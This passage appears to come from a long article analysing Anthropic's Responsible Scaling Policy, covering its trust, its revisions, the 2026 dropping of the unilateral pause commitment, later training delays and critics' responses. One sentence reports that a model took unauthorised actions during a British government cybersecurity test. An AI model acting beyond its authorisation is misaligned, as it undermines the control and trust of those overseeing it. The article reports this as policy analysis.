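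The LTBT consists of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. It started with five, including Paul Christiano, whose idea the policy had drawn on. Under version 1.0, Anthropic had to consult the trust before changing the policy, but the board could adopt a change that every trustee opposed. The policy also gave the trustees no power to order a pause. Their real influence was over the board, because Anthropic expected the trust to elect a majority of the directors within four years.

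The trust gained some direct powers in 2026. Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models and explain why it is going ahead with them. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. According to Anthropic, version 3.2 (April 2026) lets the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Changes to the policy still require only consultation with the trust.

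### Amendment, emergency and the conduct of rivals

The simplest way out of the pause commitment was to amend it. Anthropic expected most changes to be small, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests, but it did not limit the board to small ones. A pause could therefore last only as long as the board was willing to keep the rule that required it. Anthropic had to publish a change before acting on it, so it could not abandon the rule in secret, but there was no minimum period of notice. Since version 3.0, Anthropic may publish a change on the day it takes effect.

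In version 1.0, Anthropic also said it could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped. AI would also have to be useful in defending against that threat. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and would make its case public as far as possible. Ordinary commercial competition, even with a careless company, would not have qualified.

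In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out lowering a model's safety level on the grounds that a rival's model was just as dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom".

Thirteen months later, version 2.0 allowed something close to that excuse, again in a footnote. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that its own models would then add only a little to the danger. In that case, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The other developer no longer had to be anything like a rogue state. As Williams and Freund point out, the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle.

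The introduction to the same document still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The document also kept the rules on pausing, in a softer form. If the required safeguards were late, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If that was impossible, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights, and would pause the training of any model at least as capable until security was good enough.

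### The end of the unilateral pause commitment

Anthropic removed the commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME magazine it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also quoted a board member who preferred flexibility to "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

In the policy, Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem. It argued that a developer that paused alone would let less careful rivals set the pace of development and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

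Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to pay for very costly safeguards or stop work, which gave the company an incentive to conclude that the model had not crossed it. With no pause at stake, Anthropic should find it easier to admit that a model is dangerous.

The second argument is more interesting, because the first was already available in 2023. Anthropic knew then that rivals might not pause, and still wrote a footnote to stop itself from using their conduct as an excuse. The incentive to underrate a model's danger is harder to see in advance, and it affects any policy in which a company grades its own tests. But admitting danger also means less if the company doesn't have to act on it. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted others to act,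 whereas reporting unacceptable risk and justifying deployment anyway will not have the same effect. On balance, they still prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept.

Two conditional promises to delay remain. Both concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce in one year as much AI progress as would take two years at the average pace of 2018–2024.

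- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

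Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic worried about that case most, and it is also where a binding promise would have been hardest to keep. Version 2.0 started from strong protections that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless, while Version 3.0 starts from weaker protections that Anthropic will raise if rivals are careful or far behind.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 of the policy (April 2026) that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it.

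### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic has used that freedom at least twice. As Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune, it paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government cybersecurity test.

The second delay did not follow an incident. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described several steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily to slow down. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, according to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading US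 companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The training delay looks a lot like version 1.0's requirement to stop training a model close to the next level until the security was good enough. But in 2023 Anthropic had promised to pause if a test result required it and to resume once the published safeguards were in place. In 2026 its leaders decided they wanted a higher standard, and chose when to apply it and for how long. In the same essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe building AI safely was impossible. He proposed legislation to govern the pace of the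 whole industry.

A discretionary delay is also hard for outsiders to assess. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next few weeks on fine-tuning anyway. Amodei's statement does not settle this. Under version 1.0, Anthropic would still have run the tests itself, but outsiders could have compared its decision with a rule it had already published.

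## How commentators received the policy at launch

The general press seems to have paid version 1.0 little attention. City AM reported Kaplan's hope that rivals would follow in October 2023, but the detailed reviews came from AI safety and policy researchers. Most of them wrote on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, discussion sites that Anthropic staff also use. The policy's most prominent defenders had helped write it or advised on it, while its main critics did not work for the company.

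### Whether it was a form of pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter calling on developers to pause training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Supporters of the letter now had to decide whether Anthropic's policy was a step towards such a pause or a way of avoiding one.

Evan Hubinger (2023), in *RSPs are pauses done right*, argued that the policy was a step in the right direction. He disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic and had helped draft it. He reasoned that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and that an RSP can state that condition along with the test results that would start the pause. Even people who wanted a full stop, he argued, could campaign for thresholds that no developer could meet. He thought companies and governments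 would accept a conditional pause more readily than an immediate halt, because they would be giving up possible future gains instead of present ones. He added that people who doubted that language models would ever become dangerous could agree too, since the strictest rules would never apply if they were right.

Hubinger's plan went well beyond Anthropic's document. Companies would adopt RSPs, and governments would turn them into law. By the time models might be capable of taking control from humans, researchers would have learned to examine a model's inner workings well enough to rule out deception. A developer that could not pass such an examination would have to stop scaling until it could. Hubinger presented this as one way things could go well, not as a prediction.

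Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, replied beneath Hubinger's post and objected to the presumption that a pause would be temporary. He argued that developers might reach a point, if they had not already, where nobody knew how to make the next generation of systems safe, and that there might be no way to do it. He also argued that if a company pauses by itself until it believes things are safe, the competitive pressures that drive scaling discourage it from pausing and then encourage it to resume as soon as possible. Aguirre wanted developers to prove to outside authorities that scaling was safe before they went ahead.

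Hubinger also wanted governments to make RSPs compulsory, so the two men disagreed mostly about what companies should do until then. Amodei made agreement harder in a podcast interview in October 2023. He said the policy "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary", which another reader quoted under Hubinger's post, and he described an outright pause as an extreme position that did not make much sense to him. Several critics said they would have welcomed the policy more warmly if its supporters had presented it as a stopgap and called for stronger government action.

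Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubted that the policy could cause a pause, because the conditions for training an ASL-3 model were mostly security measures that Anthropic could carry out whenever it chose. He could not picture the company wanting to scale and being unable to. Hubinger answered that Anthropic would have to stop if a model approached ASL-3 before the security was ready. He conceded that this was a relatively weak commitment and that much depended on how Anthropic defined ASL-4, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would force a pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the market's estimate had fallen to about 0% by April 2026.

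Paul Christiano was not a neutral judge either, since RSPs were his idea and he was one of the LTBT's first trustees. But he claimed less for the policy than Hubinger did. He thought very good RSPs, effectively implemented, might cut the risk from AI about tenfold, which would still leave a great deal of risk. He thought Anthropic's preliminary version helped by making protective measures urgent and a pause more likely if they were late. He did not expect voluntary policies to become universal or to have adequate oversight, so he wanted regulation as well, and he said he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he had believed they made regulation harder. He thought a lasting, enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce risk further but would be politically difficult and very costly.

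### Whether it managed risk

Siméon Campos made the most thorough criticism in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Campos worked on AI standards in European and international bodies and had been studying safety rules in dangerous industries, chiefly nuclear power. In standard risk management, an organisation decides how likely and how severe a harm it will accept. It then searches for everything that could cause such harm, estimates each risk, and reduces the risks to within those limits. Campos found that RSPs left out important parts of this process.

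Anthropic had described dangerous capabilities but had not said what probability of disaster it would accept. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator requires reactor designs to limit core damage to no more than once in 10,000 years. Anthropic wrote only that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world or to defeat simple security. Campos pointed out that this could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand, and he did not think Anthropic's staff could show that the risk was below one in a thousand. If something the company had called unlikely happened, nobody could tell whether it had managed the risk badly or been unlucky.

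The criticism was fair, though the comparison with reactors is demanding. Engineers understand how reactors fail, whereas in 2023 any figure for a future language model would have been largely guesswork. Campos had anticipated this point. He argued that in risk management, being unable to show that a risk is acceptably low is itself a failure. No company training the largest models could have met that standard, regardless of its policy.

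He also objected that Anthropic had no systematic process for finding risks. It tested for dangers it already had in mind, whereas the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought their accident was possible. Campos asked forecasters and AI safety researchers for the annual probability that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several estimates exceeded 1%, and the highest was 5%. Because he asked his own contacts and did not report how many, the figures show only that some informed people were alarmed. He proposed replacing these figures with estimates from an independent panel, using a published method. Christiano was more optimistic about the same level, putting the chance that Anthropic's test would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%, though this still allows for a risk that no regulator would accept from a nuclear reactor.

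Campos's third objection was to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company that considers itself responsible go ahead with a dangerous system because less responsible companies would otherwise build it first. He argued that every company could use the clause, since none considers itself irresponsible, and that it "kills commitments". He was mainly criticizing the exception that ARC Evals had suggested, and was glad that Anthropic had included only a weakened version, for extreme emergencies.

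In a reply to Campos, Hubinger wrote that he found the critique frustrating because he agreed that the existing RSPs were insufficient. For him, the main question was whether putting them into law would make stronger laws easier or harder to pass later. He thought it would make them easier, since AI's growing economic importance would keep creating opportunities to legislate. Campos expected companies to lobby for a weak version and thought dangerous models would arrive before governments could improve it.

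Much of this disagreement was therefore about how much time was left, which neither man could settle from Anthropic's policy. Campos's practical suggestions did not depend on the answer. He wanted companies to call these documents "voluntary safety commitments" and to publish with them the rules they believed would be sufficient. Anthropic did something close to the second suggestion in version 3.0, which separated its own promises from its recommendations to the whole industry.

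### How definite the commitments were

Akash Wasil, an AI policy researcher, found few real commitments in the 22-page policy. The three that stood out to him were to test at least once for every fourfold increase in effective compute, to have good security before building models that could help with bioweapons, and to define ASL-4 later. He would have preferred a policy that specified the tests, the scores that would stop training, and the safeguards that would follow, with reasons to expect those safeguards to work.

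Another reader objected that nobody yet knew how to write such a policy. Wasil largely accepted this, though he thought he could improve on Anthropic's commitments in a week or two. But he concluded that companies should admit how little they knew and ask governments to step in. He worried most that policymakers would read the optimistic public statements, miss how much was still undecided and come away thinking the companies had the problem under control. Anthropic's comparison of the policy to car safety testing could have given that impression. Amodei was more candid in his speech at the UK summit, where he called the policy almost certainly imperfect and no substitute for regulation.

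The largest gap was ASL-4. Hubinger defended leaving it open because researchers had no reliable way to measure whether they understood a model, and any test written in 2023 would have been easy to game. He asked for an "explicitly empty hole" that later research could fill. Joe Collman replied that waiting would tempt companies to choose the strongest measures they could achieve while still scaling, instead of measures that were clearly sufficient. He turned out to be largely right. Karnofsky, who led the policy's later revision, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that a company should set ambitious but achievable goals, and that deriving them from what would make risk low had worked badly.

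The security measures were vague in a different way. One reader correctly noted that Anthropic's list often described what labs "should" do without stating what Anthropic would do. For example, it recommended rewarding outsiders for reporting security flaws, but Anthropic had no public program for this at the time. A second reader replied, also correctly, that the company had at least committed to a deadline, since the measures had to be in place before it trained an ASL-3 model.

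The policy was clear about theft by states but set a low standard. Anthropic aimed only to make stealing an ASL-3 model expensive for a state. Campos thought this implied a significant chance that Russia or China would steal one, and wrote that he knew of no RSP supporter who denied it. Mowshowitz agreed that a state might well consider the theft worth the expense, but thought it much better for Anthropic to admit the weakness than to hide it.

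David Krueger, an AI researcher then at the University of Cambridge, questioned the tests. Hubinger had written that, with fine-tuning and careful engineering, developers could measure a model's capabilities "reliably and robustly". Krueger strongly disagreed in a 22 November 2023 comment on the post. He wrote that people keep discovering new ways to get more out of a model, such as having it reason step by step, and that they also build models into larger systems that can do much more than the model alone. He argued that a developer testing its own model has privileged access but is competing with the ingenuity of the entire world.

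Hubinger conceded that his statement had probably been too strong. He still thought the problem was manageable, since such techniques had so far added little compared with scaling, and step-by-step reasoning did not help much on most tasks. He added that a developer could test whether a model was able to correct its own mistakes, and restrict access to models that could. Krueger's argument was stronger. A year later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had not let the model reason step by step, and developers had begun training models to reason this way, with large gains on hard problems. Restricting access would have reduced the danger, but at a commercial cost that the policy did not require Anthropic to accept.

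### How Anthropic compared with other companies

For the UK summit, the British government had asked other companies the same questions about safety, so reviewers could compare Anthropic's policy with their responses. Nate Soares, who led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), ranked the companies in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). MIRI wanted an indefinite halt to progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and Hubinger had worked there before joining Anthropic. Soares ranked Anthropic first, followed closely by OpenAI. Google DeepMind and Microsoft were well behind, Amazon was far worse than either, and Meta came last. He preferred Anthropic's policy to OpenAI's mainly because it seemed to take the possibility of ASL-4 more seriously.

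He would nevertheless have given every company an F. He thought there was no responsible way to scale frontier AI, so a company that stated when it would pause had only taken a first step. He wanted developers to promise not to scale unless particular conditions made it necessary. He also called for independent actuaries to assess each company's risk, so that the public would not have to take the company's word for it.

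Matthew Gray, who read the answers more closely for the MIRI review, considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's about equally good. He found Anthropic "aspirational about security" because it had advocated better security but lacked the large technology companies' decades of experience. Reviewers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge ranked Anthropic clearly first, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI roughly level behind it. They assessed only whether the answers met the government's requests, a much easier test than whether the policies were adequate.

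Mowshowitz also placed Anthropic first and OpenAI a clear second. He thought Anthropic meant its policy to have consequences, while most of the other submissions read like diplomacy. He singled out its promise to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. But he called the sections on future models IOUs, and thought only the limits on deployment had real force, because Anthropic could lift the limits on training by improving its security, however dangerous the model itself was. He was also alarmed that if Anthropic found it had underestimated a released model, it planned to assess the danger before withdrawing the model. He thought it should withdraw the model first.

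These rankings support Anthropic's claim to have gone further than its rivals in 2023. They are weaker evidence that its policy was good, because the reviewers who ranked it highest on quality also found it inadequate.

### How the judgements held up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety group that has worked with Anthropic, assessed the policy after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own. He considered it an important catalyst for theirs but thought Anthropic had presented it misleadingly. People had taken it to mean that the company would pause until its safeguards were sufficient, but the text allowed the board to weaken the requirements instead of pausing. Greenblatt expected Anthropic to proceed without adequate safeguards if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, and he suspected that many employees had not thought about this. He also doubted that the Long-Term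 Benefit Trust (LTBT) would restrain the company, since it had appointed only one director when it could have appointed three of the five.

He criticised Anthropic's candour more than its likely conduct. He thought other companies' policies were substantially worse, and that a comparatively responsible developer would probably be right to keep going. He wanted the leadership to tell employees how likely the company was to abandon its commitments to stay competitive. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, which answered much of that question.

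Some of the defenders' predictions came true. Karnofsky believes that without something very much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks in the areas it chose to protect, because the work needed cooperation from teams with other priorities. That supports Christiano's claim that the policy would create urgency, although Karnofsky is an insider and is unsure whether the result justified the effort. Hubinger correctly predicted that voluntary policies would lead to laws requiring similar documents, but those laws have not imposed the strict limits his plan relied on. He said in 2026 that people should now have less confidence in the theory behind RSPs.

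The critics were more accurate about the pause. Campos had approved of Anthropic's exception to it because it was narrow, but in version 2.0 the company widened it to cover cases where competitors were careless. In 2026 Anthropic cited competition as a reason for ending the commitment, much as Aguirre had feared. Campos was also right that a capability threshold does not measure how large the risk is. Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections as a precaution. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months later the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a well-resourced randomised trial.

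The 2026 revision started an argument about what Anthropic had originally promised. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had already said in a podcast interview that pausing regardless of what others did "was never the intent" of RSPs. He explained part of his reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), arguing that most AI companies did not secretly want to slow down, so Anthropic's rivals would be pleased if it withdrew from the race.

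Readers cited the text of version 1.0, in which Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, if its safety procedures fell behind. Mowshowitz reproduced an earlier exchange in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger responded by quoting the promise, noting that it was in large bold type, and calling the complaint lazy. Habryka said that Anthropic employees had told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company, though he exempted Karnofsky, who he said had always been more guarded with him. Hubinger replied that he had only defended the clarity of the conditions and had never claimed that Anthropic could not change them.

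The readers had the stronger case about the document. Version 1.0 did not make the pause depend on other companies pausing too, and it allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Anthropic had reserved the right to amend it, however, and Karnofsky may well be describing accurately what he had hoped for from RSPs. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supported the revision, conceded most of the readers' case in comments that Mowshowitz quoted. He wrote that much of the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they proved to be. He called this poor judgement and included himself among those at fault. He also said that staff had been discussing something like version 3.0 since January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

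Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said he had never believed in the policy and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. A reader searched for an earlier statement in which he had called it that and could not find one. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic to keep citing its competitors as a reason to go ahead, and promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. In November 2026, Amodei announced a training delay of at least six weeks, which may or may not be long enough to count.
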